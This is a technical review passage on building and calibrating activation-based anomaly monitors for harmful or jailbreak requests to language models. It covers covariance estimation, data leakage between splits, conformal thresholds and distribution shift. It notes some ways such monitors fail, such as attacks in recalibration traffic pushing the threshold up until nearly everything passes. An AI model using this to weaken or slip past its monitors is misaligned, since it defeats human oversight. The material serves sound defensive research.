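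The chemical data have 14 batches with three measurements each, and the batches' squared distances add up to 39, which is 3 × 13. The first batch has an impurity reading of 14.92, while all the others lie between 16.7 and 17.6. Its squared distance is 10.9, which exceeds the upper control limit of 7.14, the 97.5th percentile of the Beta form. The same percentile of the F form is about 17.6, which no batch used in the fit could reach, because the largest possible squared distance with 14 batches is 13²/14, or about 12.1. Using the 7.14 limit for new batches would flag about 19% of the normal ones instead of 2.5%.

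Language-model activations have far more dimensions, so the gap is larger. The next table uses d = 4,096, a common activation length for models with about eight billion parameters. Its figures are calculated on the assumption that the fitted and fresh examples come from the same Gaussian distribution. The AUROC treats the fresh benign examples as OOD, and the last column gives the share of them that score above the 99th percentile of the fit scores.

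| Fit examples | Mean D² inside the fit | Mean D² when fresh | AUROC, fresh against fitted | Fresh benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,700 | 1.00 | about 100% |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 4,460 | 0.997 | about 94% |
| 500,000 | 4,096 | 4,130 | 0.60 | about 2.7% |

With 50,000 examples the means differ by only 9%, but that separates the groups almost completely because scores in high dimensions bunch tightly around their mean. The difference is 366, while the standard deviation is roughly 90 to 100. Once n is much larger than d, the gap is roughly d^1.5/(√2 · n) standard deviations. Bringing the false AUROC down to 0.51 would take about five million examples, so keeping the benign test examples out of the fit is a simpler remedy than collecting more data.

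Suppose a builder fits fewer examples than dimensions, such as 1,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions, and uses the pseudo-inverse. Unless some of the activations are duplicates or otherwise linearly dependent, all 1,000 texts have a squared distance of exactly 999²/1,000, or 998.001, so their scores don't show which texts are unusual.

Dai, Holgersson and Karlsson (2014), in *Estimating Individual Mahalanobis Distance in High-Dimensional Data*, derive the same inflation for leave-one-out distances, which score each example against a fit to all the others. If d/n tends to a constant c below 1, the leave-one-out distance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − c) on average, while the distance for an example included in the fit has the right average. The leave-one-out result is the one that applies to a monitor, because a monitor scores only new inputs. The effect doesn't depend on strictly Gaussian data.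 Holgersson and Dai, in *High-dimensional CLTs for individual Mahalanobis distances*, prove under general moment conditions that two closely related estimators of the distance centre on different values when the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size.

A builder with little data can compute leave-one-out scores for the fit examples without refitting n times. If h is an example's distance under the fit that includes it, divided by n, then q = h/(1 − h), with a small correction for the estimated mean, and q gives the left-out distance.

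The same flaw is more obvious in nearest-neighbour scores, because a stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With k = 1, every fit example scores 0 and every fresh one scores higher, so the AUROC between them is 1, unless a fresh example duplicates a stored one. With a larger k, the stored example takes up one of its own k places, so its score is the distance to the (k − 1)th nearest other example. That hardly matters at k = 1,000 but can matter at k = 5. The builder can correct this exactly by removing each stored example from its own list of neighbours, because the detector has no mean or covariance for the example to distort.

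### What a poor covariance estimate costs on fresh data

If both the benign and OOD test examples are fresh, the inflation applies to both and the false signal disappears. But the covariance estimate is still poor, which makes real anomalies harder to detect.

*Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) explains why. When n is close to d, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample covariance do not converge to the true ones, and with enough measurement noise the distance can fail completely. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory shows that the estimated variances spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, they run from 0.009 to 3.6. The distance divides by these estimates, so it gives one direction about 400 times the weight of another with the same true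 variance.

Estimating the mean does little harm compared with estimating the covariance. Dai and colleagues calculate that the correlation between estimated and true distances tends to 1 when only the mean is estimated, and to √(1 − d/n) when only the covariance is. They derive this for examples used in the fit, but the same factor applies to detection on fresh data. If the OOD inputs differ from the benign ones only by a shift in the mean, estimating the covariance multiplies the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, by √(1 − d/n). The next table applies this to a shift that a detector with the exact covariance would separate with an AUROC of 0.90, calculated for Gaussian data with d = 4,096.

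| Fit examples | Range of estimated variances (true value 1) | Factor √(1 − d/n) | AUROC instead of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 to 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 to 1.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 500,000 | 0.83 to 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

About ten fit examples per dimension keep the loss near 5% of the separation, and fifty keep it near 1%. For 4,096 dimensions, that means about 41,000 and 205,000 examples. These numbers apply to independent examples. If a builder generates 50,000 prompts from a few hundred templates, the covariance estimate will be much less accurate than one from 50,000 independent prompts.

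Experiments on small fit sets broadly agree. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares the plain covariance with shrunken versions on user queries sorted by intent. With five examples per intent, the shrunken versions outperformed the plain one on every dataset. One dataset, CLINC150, has 150 intents, so its fit set had only 750 examples, too few to make the plain 768 × 768 covariance invertible. With ten examples per intent (1,500 for CLINC150), the plain covariance was competitive. The Gaussian calculation still gives a loss of about 30% at two examples per dimension, so a competitive result there may mean only that shrinkage recovers little of that loss.

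### When whitening helps and when it hurts

Estimation error does the most damage in the directions where benign data vary least, because whitening multiplies those directions the most. Let Δ be the difference between the OOD mean and the benign mean, and let sᵢ be the share of its squared length along the ith eigenvector of the true covariance Σ. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, writes the separation as

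Mahalanobis: ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = ‖Δ‖² ∑ᵢ sᵢ/λᵢ

Euclidean: ‖Δ‖² ∑ᵢ sᵢ = ‖Δ‖².

Suppose the shift has squared length 1, with 99% of it along a direction with variance 4 and 1% along a direction with variance 0.01. The wide direction contributes 0.99/4, or about 0.25, to the Mahalanobis separation, and the narrow one contributes 0.01/0.01 = 1. So 1% of the shift's squared length produces 80% of the separation. If the fit underestimates the narrow variance as 0.001, that direction's contribution rises to 10, but the average amount it adds to benign scores also rises to 10. The detector's scores then mostly reflect ordinary variation along one badly estimated direction.

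Whitening can lower AUROC even with unlimited data. AUROC depends on the separation between benign and out-of-distribution scores relative to the spread of the benign scores. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the benign scores is √(2d) for the squared Mahalanobis distance and √(2∑λᵢ²) for the squared Euclidean distance. For a small shift along a single eigenvector, whitening therefore helps if the variance along that eigenvector is below the root mean square of all the variances, and hurts if it is above. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, the low-variance directions carried most of the signal, which favours whitening, but in other representations they may carry almost none.

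Balachandran measured this for a detector that switches off random groups of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and records how the output vector changes. This gives each input a "signature" of 77 numbers, and he fits a Gaussian to these signatures. In the four settings he tested, the 10% of directions with the largest variance contained between 86% and 94% of the OOD shift. The 10% with the smallest variance contained at most 0.5% of the shift, yet accounted for 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis separation.

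He then set α, the weight of the identity in the shrunken covariance, to fixed values from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (Euclidean distance). The AUROCs are averages over five random seeds.

| Benign data and OOD data | α = 0 (full whitening) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, newsgroup posts | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.908 |
| The same pair, with random noise in place of switched-off heads | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 0.907 |
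| CIFAR-10, SVHN digits | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Scanned documents, advertisements | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Scanned documents, forms | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Film reviews, sentence pairs from MNLI | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.808 |

Shrinkage improved results by up to 0.08 in four settings and worsened them by up to 0.03 in the other two. In the first row, a little shrinkage made results slightly worse but a lot improved them, so a search over only small values would have led to the wrong conclusion.

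Balachandran gives two reasons for the gains. Whitening favours directions without signal, and it amplifies estimation error in those directions. The first may matter more, since estimating a covariance in 77 dimensions takes relatively few examples. His main detector sets α by the Ledoit–Wolf formula, and its AUROCs on the first two rows, 0.868 and 0.838, match the sweep at an α of a few percent or less. If the formula did set α that low, the covariance was accurate enough by its criterion to need almost no shrinkage, even though Euclidean distance was best in those settings. A builder can't rely on the formula to find the α that gives the best detection.

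It is also unclear how far the sweep's results apply to raw activations, which have thousands of dimensions and a different spectrum. Balachandran cites a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that reports a similar gain on ImageNet from moving the covariance towards the identity. *COMBOOD* (2026), also on images, varied a regularisation constant from zero to infinity, at which point the score becomes Euclidean distance. It found that a value of 1 worked well for every network and dataset tried, but it computed the AUROCs for this comparison on the test sets.

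Very small variances can make the computation fail. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* could not include one competing method in its comparison on features from DINO, an image encoder trained without labels, because that method's whitening step returned undefined values.

### How low effective dimension can reduce the requirement

The number of examples needed to fit the plain Mahalanobis distance depends on the full d, even when the activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, as they often do. Rescaling the activations along any direction leaves every distance unchanged, so the losses in the tables depend only on n and d.

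The fit needs fewer benign examples only if the score gives less weight to low-variance directions. With a ridge term r, a direction with variance λ adds about λ/(λ + r) to the average benign score instead of 1, and the sum of these terms is the effective dimension. Suppose 50 directions have variance 1, the other 4,046 have variance 0.001, and r is 0.1. The high-variance directions add 0.91 each and the low-variance ones 0.01 each, for a total of about 86. With 5,000 fit examples, the false AUROC between fitted and fresh examples would then be roughly 0.55 instead of 1.00. However, the detector would lose most of its sensitivity to anomalies in the 4,046 low-variance directions.

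Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) reduce the dimension differently in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In some of their models, an activation of 4,096 numbers becomes 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active. They group the safe examples into K clusters and keep only the k features most often active (the mask). They then score an input by the sum of absolute differences from its nearest cluster centre over those features.

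Within a cluster, the safe examples vary along few directions. Chen and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the features most often active in each cluster. The median count was between 17.5 and 40.5 in the five models for which they report it. In GPT-OSS-20B, clustering contributed almost nothing to the low count, which fell from 78 with all the features to 18 with a single mask for the whole dataset, and to 17.5 when each cluster had its own mask.

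Their theorem compares the detector fitted on n safe examples with an ideal one that has the exact cluster centres and mask, at the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on a fresh safe input with probability at most η + L·ε, where

ε = ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) · (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ))).

Here s is the largest number of masked features that vary within any cluster, and π is the share of safe data in the smallest cluster. The constant v bounds the typical distance from a cluster's centre, and B bounds the maximum distance. L limits how densely safe scores can lie around the threshold, because a small error in the score changes many decisions if many scores are close to the threshold. The term ρ represents errors in the cluster centres, and η represents errors in assigning new inputs to clusters.

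For a fixed π, the number of examples needed to keep the sampling part of ε small grows in proportion to s, which can be no larger than k. The full number of features, d₂, enters only through a condition for finding the right mask:

n ≥ (8/γ²) · log(4d₂/δ)

where γ is the gap between the frequencies of the kth and the (k + 1)th most active features. Doubling d₂ from 16,384 raises this requirement by only about 5% at δ = 0.05, which is the sense in which the bound tolerates high dimension.

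The condition on the gap γ is harder to meet. With about 206,000 safe examples per model, Chen and colleagues would need a gap of at least 2.3 percentage points. If the mask keeps 200 features, neighbouring frequencies differ by at most about half a point on average, because all frequencies lie between 0 and 1. A gap of 2.3 points exactly at the cutoff would therefore be unlikely. A smaller gap need not hurt the detector in practice, because swapping two features of almost equal frequency may change little, but the theorem does not cover that case.

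The sampling term is also loose. With 206,000 examples, 100 equal clusters and s = 200, it comes to about 0.44v + 1.9B, while the score can't exceed about 14B. The bound therefore shows how the error scales, but a builder can't use it to work out how many examples to collect.

Chen and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their introduction, which describes the required sample as growing only logarithmically with the dimensions of the activations and of the feature space. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder is given or was trained on separate data, and it does not bound the clustering errors ρ and η, both of which could grow with dimension. The score it covers is built from averages and frequencies, so part of that score's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance comes from not having to estimate a covariance, and would remain without any sparsity. The theorem also compares decisions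 only on safe inputs. Whether unsafe inputs score above the threshold depends on how they are distributed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity alone cannot determine this.

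## Theory: dividing the data and setting a threshold

A larger fit set improves the estimate of where benign activations lie. Builders still have to choose a layer, set a threshold and measure the detector's performance, and each of these steps can go wrong if it reuses data from another step.

### What happens when two roles share data

The table gives the damage for each pair of roles, assuming a target FPR of 1%, 32 candidate layers with independent errors, and 1,000 calibration examples. Rows that involve fit data use the earlier case of 50,000 fit examples in 4,096 dimensions.

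| Data shared between | What goes wrong | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and calibration | Fit examples score too low, and so does the threshold | 94% of fresh benign inputs flagged |
| Fit and evaluation | Benign test examples score too low | AUROC of 0.997 with no real difference to detect |
| Fit and selection | Settings that overfit look best, such as k = 1 or no ridge | Depends on the settings tried |
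| Selection and calibration | The chosen layer tends to have a threshold that is low by luck | True FPR of up to 1.8% |
| Selection and evaluation | The result includes the luck of the chosen layer | Up to 0.02 AUROC |
| Calibration and evaluation | The reported FPR equals its target by construction | True FPR unknown, AUROC unaffected |

The fit set must be separate from all other data. Calibration and evaluation data are the safest pair to merge, and merging them is harmless if the builder reports only AUROC, which needs no threshold.

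Using the same data to select a detector and calibrate its threshold is a subtler mistake. Suppose a builder sets a 1% threshold for each of 32 layers on the same 1,000 benign examples and keeps the layer that catches the most OOD inputs. A layer whose threshold is low by chance catches more OOD inputs, but it also flags more benign ones. If chance differences in the thresholds alone decided the choice, the chosen layer's true FPR would average about 1.8%. With two or three candidate layers the effect is much smaller, and a builder short of data might accept it.

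After choosing the layer and settings, the builder can also move the benign selection examples into the fit set and refit before calibrating. The only drawback is that a ridge chosen for the smaller fit set may be slightly too large for the expanded one.

### Unseen by the detector, unseen by the network

"Held out" can mean that an example was not used to fit the detector, or that it was not used to train the network. An image from the network's training set can be held out in the first sense but not the second.

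The difference matters because training changes a classifier's weights until the activations for training images of the same class are close together. Part of that change fits quirks of individual images and does not generalise, so the activations for new images of the class spread more widely. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) explains in statistical terms that scores on training inputs are not interchangeable with scores on new inputs, because the training inputs helped to determine the weights.

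In high dimensions, a detector can separate two groups of activations that differ only slightly in spread. Suppose new benign activations have 5% more variance than training activations in each of 4,096 directions, and there are enough training inputs to fit the Gaussian exactly. New benign inputs then have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 4,301, against 4,096 for training inputs, and the AUROC between the two groups is 0.94. A threshold that flags 1% of training inputs would flag nearly half of the new ones. If an evaluation took its benign examples from the network's training set and its OOD examples from elsewhere, this difference would look like successful detection.

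Haroush and colleagues tested how much this matters for their detector, which turns the largest value in each channel of an image network into a p-value and combines the p-values across channels and layers. When they estimated all the reference distributions on the network's training images, the p-values for new images were still uniformly distributed or larger for most networks, as they should be, but for one network, a ResNet-34, they were too small over part of the range. This check used the largest p-value over all classes, which raises the values and could hide some of the effect.

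They then calibrated the final score on 800 held-out images per class and checked it on another 200, and the p-values were uniform. Detection barely changed. Average recall at a 5% FPR was 98.1% in both experiments over the 12 test cases they share (six pairs of datasets, each run on two networks). Both experiments set the 5% threshold on test images, so the comparison shows that fitting on training images did little harm to the ranking, but not what FPR a threshold taken from training images would have produced. A Mahalanobis distance may be more sensitive than this detector because it adds up small differences over thousands of directions.

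The detector can therefore be fitted on the network's training inputs, as long as the calibration and evaluation inputs were not used to train the network or fit the detector. This is common practice in image research. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, describes the standard Mahalanobis detector as taking its class means from the training set and its threshold from an in-distribution validation set. For language models, the risk is probably greatest with a guard model fine-tuned for several epochs on a few thousand safe conversations. A document that appeared once among trillions of words of pretraining text should have much less influence on its own activations.

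### Splitting by group

A random split can fail even if no example appears twice. Benign collections often contain paraphrases of one question, successive turns of one conversation, or hundreds of prompts that differ only in the name inserted into a template. A token-level detector also gets many related vectors from each text. If one paraphrase goes into the fit set and another into the calibration set, the second has a near-copy among the stored vectors and gets a very low score. Questions from new users have no such copy, so the threshold will be too low for them.

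The remedy is to give every example a group label before splitting the data and to keep each group within a single split. Overlapping groups have to be merged, so if a prompt shares a template with one example and paraphrases another, all three belong in the same group. The rule also applies to OOD examples, because a reworded version of an attack used to choose the layer doesn't test the detector on a new attack.

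Groups also reduce the amount of information in a calibration set. A standard result from survey statistics says that m examples in groups of size g are worth about

m/(1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two group members in whether they exceed the threshold. With 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, 20 per template, and ρ = 0.5, the calibration set is worth about 95 independent prompts. Collecting more prompts from the same templates would hardly help.

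The simplest approach is to calibrate on one randomly chosen example per group. If the monitor flags whole conversations, the natural choice is to calibrate on one score per conversation, computed exactly as it will be in use. For example, a monitor that takes the highest score over all turns would be calibrated on each conversation's highest score. A 1% FPR then applies to conversations, and the rate per message will be different.

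A system whose prompts will always come from the same fixed templates is an exception. Its normal traffic consists of new prompts from those templates, so splitting the data within each template estimates the right error rate.

### From a score to a p-value

The calibration set turns a score into a decision. Let s be the score of a new input and s₁, …, s_m the scores of m calibration examples, with higher scores meaning less typical. The conformal p-value is

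p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s)/(m + 1),

and the monitor flags the input if p is at most the target FPR, α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this method for outlier detection. For a benign input, the guarantee is

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new benign score is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so it is among the top j with probability j/(m + 1), and ties only lower the chance of a flag. The guarantee holds even if the activations are not Gaussian or the covariance estimate is poor. A poor detector still gets the right FPR, though it may detect few out-of-distribution inputs. But the builder must fix the score,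 including its layer and settings, without using the calibration data.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration examples and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the monitor will never flag anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that a builder might have drawn. For one particular set, the true FPR can be higher or lower than α. If the scores are continuous and the examples independent, Bates and colleagues give its distribution, which they take from earlier work, as

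FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(m + 1)α⌋.

With m = 1,000 and α = 0.01, ℓ is 10, so the monitor flags any input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. The true FPR follows Beta(10, 991), which has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3%. For 95% of calibration sets, it lies between 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms a day if the monitor sees a million harmless conversations daily. The next table applies the formula to other calibration set sizes for the same 1% target.

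| Calibration examples | Threshold | Central 95% of true FPRs | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% | Under 0.01% |

The relative spread is roughly 1/√(mα), so a 0.1% target needs ten times as many calibration examples as a 1% target for the same relative precision. If the 2,160 conversations used to set Feng and colleagues' 1% threshold were independent, the true FPR on fresh conversations of the same kind would probably lie between 0.6% and 1.4%.

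Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta law on SVHN, which comes with about 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% FPR, and measured the true FPR on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 results had parameters very close to the predicted ones.

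A builder who wants more than a guarantee on the average FPR can use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, flagging only inputs that score above the sixth-highest calibration score keeps the true FPR at or below 1% with about 93% probability. This threshold lowers the average FPR to 0.6%, but the monitor also catches fewer anomalies.

This correction holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously, so the builder can choose a threshold after seeing the calibration scores. These p-values are larger than ordinary ones. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

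### When harmless inputs change

When the distribution of benign inputs shifts after calibration, the calibration and test scores are no longer exchangeable, and the guarantee on the false positive rate (FPR) no longer holds. If benign scores are roughly normal and a new format raises them all by half a standard deviation, a 1% FPR becomes 3.4%, and a rise of one standard deviation makes it 9%. More calibration data from before the change does not help.

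A shift in a small part of the traffic can raise the overall FPR considerably. Feng and colleagues' combined detector, which had no Swahili in its fit data, flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation. If 2% of the harmless traffic moved to Swahili, the overall FPR would rise from 1% to about 2.9%, and two-thirds of the false alarms would involve Swahili speakers.

Changes over time can be less obvious. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon book reviews from 2005, then scored reviews from each later year up to 2014. The task stayed the same, but reviews became shorter and used more adjectives. The classifier's activations drifted away from those for the 2005 reviews, and the Mahalanobis detector separated the later years increasingly well. Park and colleagues count this as a success because such drift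 can make a classifier less reliable, and they want to detect it. In a monitor for harmful requests, similar drift in benign requests would cause a growing number of false alarms. Splitting the data by date and keeping the newest benign data for calibration and testing would reveal this problem, which a random split across all the years would hide.

Weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee if the builder knows how the traffic has changed. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) for this extension. Each calibration example counts in proportion to w(x), the ratio of its probability in the new traffic to its probability in the old:

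p = (w(x) + ∑ᵢ w(xᵢ) · [sᵢ ≥ s]) / (w(x) + ∑ᵢ w(xᵢ)),

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This works if, say, coding questions rise from 10% to 30% of the traffic. It can't help with a language that is absent from the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

When benign inputs fall into known groups, another solution is to compute a separate p-value for each group and flag an input only if the largest is at most α. Haroush and colleagues do this with image classes. With languages as the groups, this would keep the FPR at or below α on average within every language that has its own calibration examples. It would also lower recall, because an anomaly would have to look unusual for every language. Using a classifier to pick the group avoids that requirement but adds the classifier's mistakes to the error rate. By Haroush and colleagues' bound, a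 test with α = 1% and a 95% accurate classifier could flag up to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, of benign inputs.

Most builders will have to recalibrate on recent traffic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, expect their jailbreak detector to need recalibration from time to time and when it is used in specialised fields such as medicine and law. But unreviewed traffic may contain attacks. If 1,000 recent inputs include ten attacks that score above all the benign ones, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score will be set by an attack and will let nearly everything through.

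Builders might also try to detect a shift by combining the p-values from a day's traffic in one test. Fisher's method, the classic way to do this, adds up their logarithms and assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set, and one unlucky set makes many of them too small together. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a Fisher test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time, and they derive a corrected version.

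### When benign data are scarce

With only a few hundred benign examples, setting half aside for calibration hurts both the fit and the threshold. Cross-conformal methods use all n examples for both fitting and calibration. The builder divides the data into, say, ten folds, fits the detector ten times with a different fold left out each time, and scores each example with the fit that excluded it. This gives n calibration scores instead of n/2. Leave-one-out uses n folds, and for the Mahalanobis distance the builder can calculate all the leave-one-out scores from a single fit.

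New inputs can then be scored in two ways. The simple version refits the detector on all the data and compares the new input's score with the n left-out scores. The paired version keeps all ten fits. For each calibration example, it uses the fit that left that example out to score both the example and the new input, then counts how often the calibration example scores at least as high.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) compared these methods with an ordinary split on eight tables of measurements. The target false discovery rate, which is the expected share of benign inputs among those flagged, was 10%. On the smallest table, with 223 examples, a nearest-neighbour detector found 7% of the anomalies with an ordinary split, 59% with ten paired folds and 60% with paired leave-one-out. Part of this gain arises because the procedure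 for controlling false discoveries needs very small p-values when anomalies are few, and a small calibration set can't produce them. On a table of 6,435 satellite measurements, another detector, Isolation Forest, found 39% of the anomalies with either an ordinary split or ten paired folds.

Hennhöfer and Preisach acknowledge that neither version has the exact guarantee of a separate calibration set, because the fits share data. In their tests, the error rate mostly stayed near or below the target. One simple method, which draws random samples with replacement instead of using folds, reached a false discovery rate of 19% with one detector on one table, compared with 8% for its paired counterpart.

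The simple version works poorly for a Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions, because the score of a new input depends strongly on the size of the fit set. With 5,000 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, a new benign input has an average squared distance of about 22,700. A fit on nine of the ten folds has only 4,500 examples, and the average rises to 45,900. The calibration scores would be about twice as high as those of new inputs, so the monitor would flag almost nothing. Even with 50,000 examples, a 1% target would give a true FPR of roughly 0.3%. The paired version avoids this problem because both scores come from the same fit.

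### The luck of the best layer

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90, and that each measured value has a standard error of 0.01, which is about what you get with 500 benign and 500 OOD examples. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of the 32 will be on average 2.07 standard errors above zero. The layer with the highest measured AUROC will therefore appear to have an AUROC of about 0.92, but on new data it will average 0.90.

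Real layers are not independent. Haroush and colleagues found that scores were strongly correlated between neighbouring layers and, in one type of network, between distant layers too. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 0.01. The bias also shrinks if one layer is clearly better than the rest, because its selection then depends less on chance. But builders rarely vary only the layer. Trying two kinds of pooling and five ridges for each layer gives 320 combinations, for which the bias would be 0.029 if all the errors were independent.

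Comparisons between methods are least reliable when one method gets more tuning than the other. Haroush and colleagues tried eight ways of combining evidence across positions, channels and layers, and kept the best, which had an average recall of 96.4% over 18 test cases. The strongest rival, GRAM, averaged 94.9% on the same cases, and only three of the eight versions beat it. Some differences among the eight are too large and consistent to be due to chance, such as the advantage of taking the maximum over positions instead of the mean. But the best version's lead of 1.5 points over GRAM is smaller than most of the differences between versions, and some of it may come from choosing the version on the test cases.

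A separate selection set removes this bias from the reported result, though the builder may still pick a layer that isn't the best.

### Tuning on OOD examples

Choosing a layer by AUROC requires OOD examples in the selection set, and researchers disagree about whether a detector meant for unknown anomalies may use them. Early work on image detectors used them freely. ODIN, which adjusts a classifier's confidence scores, was tuned on OOD images, and Lee and colleagues set their layer weights the same way.

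Shafaei, Schmidt and Little argued in 2018 that results from two datasets, one in-distribution and one OOD, are too optimistic, because the anomalies a detector meets in use will come from some other source. They proposed a protocol with three datasets. The builder tunes the detector to separate the in-distribution data from one OOD dataset, then tests it on a different OOD dataset. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark follows a similar principle.

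One argument against tuning on OOD data is that the best detector often changes with the anomaly, so tuning on one kind can select a detector that is weak against another. In Haroush and colleagues' results for one type of network, a Mahalanobis detector tuned without OOD data caught 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images when SVHN was the benign dataset, while GRAM caught 80.4%. When CIFAR-100 was the benign dataset and SVHN the anomaly, the Mahalanobis detector caught 62.2% and GRAM caught 89.3%. Park and colleagues found the same for gradual changes. Confidence scores detected faces of people younger than those in the training data, but the Mahalanobis distance did not. For book reviews written later than the training data, the Mahalanobis distance worked and confidence scores did not.

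The same results also support the opposite position, that known anomalies should inform a detector's settings. Haroush and colleagues cite a classical theorem that no single test is the most powerful against every alternative, so a detector with default settings also detects some anomalies better than others, but its builder doesn't know which. A company that runs a chat service already has examples of past attacks, and ignoring them when choosing a layer would waste relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues go much further. They fit one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones at each of eight layers, chosen because jailbreaks stand out there. The result can be a good defence, but it is a supervised detector, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a detector fitted only to benign data would work.

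A small labelled set is best suited to a few coarse choices. With 50 attacks and 1,000 benign examples, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. A set this size is enough to reject a layer whose true AUROC is 0.70, but it gives little basis for choosing between layers with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92, or for fitting 32 separate layer weights.

If the labelled attacks fall into several families, such as role-play, ciphers and translated requests, the builder can tune on all but one family, test on the one left out, and repeat for each family. The average test result estimates how well the tuned detector handles an unfamiliar attack, provided that the new attack differs from the known families about as much as they differ from each other.

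## Experiments that measured leakage

In theory, each way of sharing data between roles distorts the results by a predictable amount. A few experiments have measured such distortions on real networks by changing which examples go into the fit set, the training data or the test set.

### A familiar class labelled as OOD

In the same preprint that analysed whitening, Balachandran tested his signature detector, which switches off some of a network's attention heads. One test used Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents sorted into classes such as memos, forms and résumés. Memos served as the near-OOD class because they resemble the other classes. The detector's AUROC was 0.326 over five random seeds, far worse than guessing.

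The data split was at fault. The network had learned memos as a class, and the training memos were still in the fit set, so the detector ranked memos as ordinary. This ranking was correct given the fit data but counted as an error in the test.

Balachandran corrected this in two ways. He first kept the network and the fit set but used advertisements, which the network had never seen, as the OOD class. The AUROC rose to 0.936, although some of the rise could be because advertisements are easier to detect than memos. He then deleted memos from the training data, retrained the network with five seeds and refitted the detector. The AUROC on memos was 0.911. The table also gives the standard scores on the network's plain activations and the result of a supervised linear classifier trained on the signatures with labels for both groups.

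| Role of the memos | Signature, Mahalanobis | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, nearest neighbour | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and fit data, labelled OOD | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Deleted from both | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The leak would have been easy to miss on plain activations. The Mahalanobis AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.72 depending on the seed, and someone building a detector who saw 0.72 might conclude that memos are hard to detect.

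Deleting the memos changed both the network and the fit set. To separate the two effects, Balachandran fine-tuned two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. For each of the four resulting networks, he labelled five classes (or five groups of classes) as OOD, one at a time. He scored each one with its training images in the fit set and again after removing them, without retraining the network. The next table shows his average Mahalanobis results for each network.

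| Network and data | AUROC, class in the fit set | AUROC, class removed from the fit set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.479 | 0.984 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.522 | 0.990 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.495 | 0.849 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.501 | 0.952 |

The fit set alone is therefore enough to cause the collapse. The figures in the last column overestimate performance on new classes, though, because these networks had learned to separate the removed classes from the rest. The ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had a Mahalanobis AUROC of only 0.589 when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which it had not trained on.

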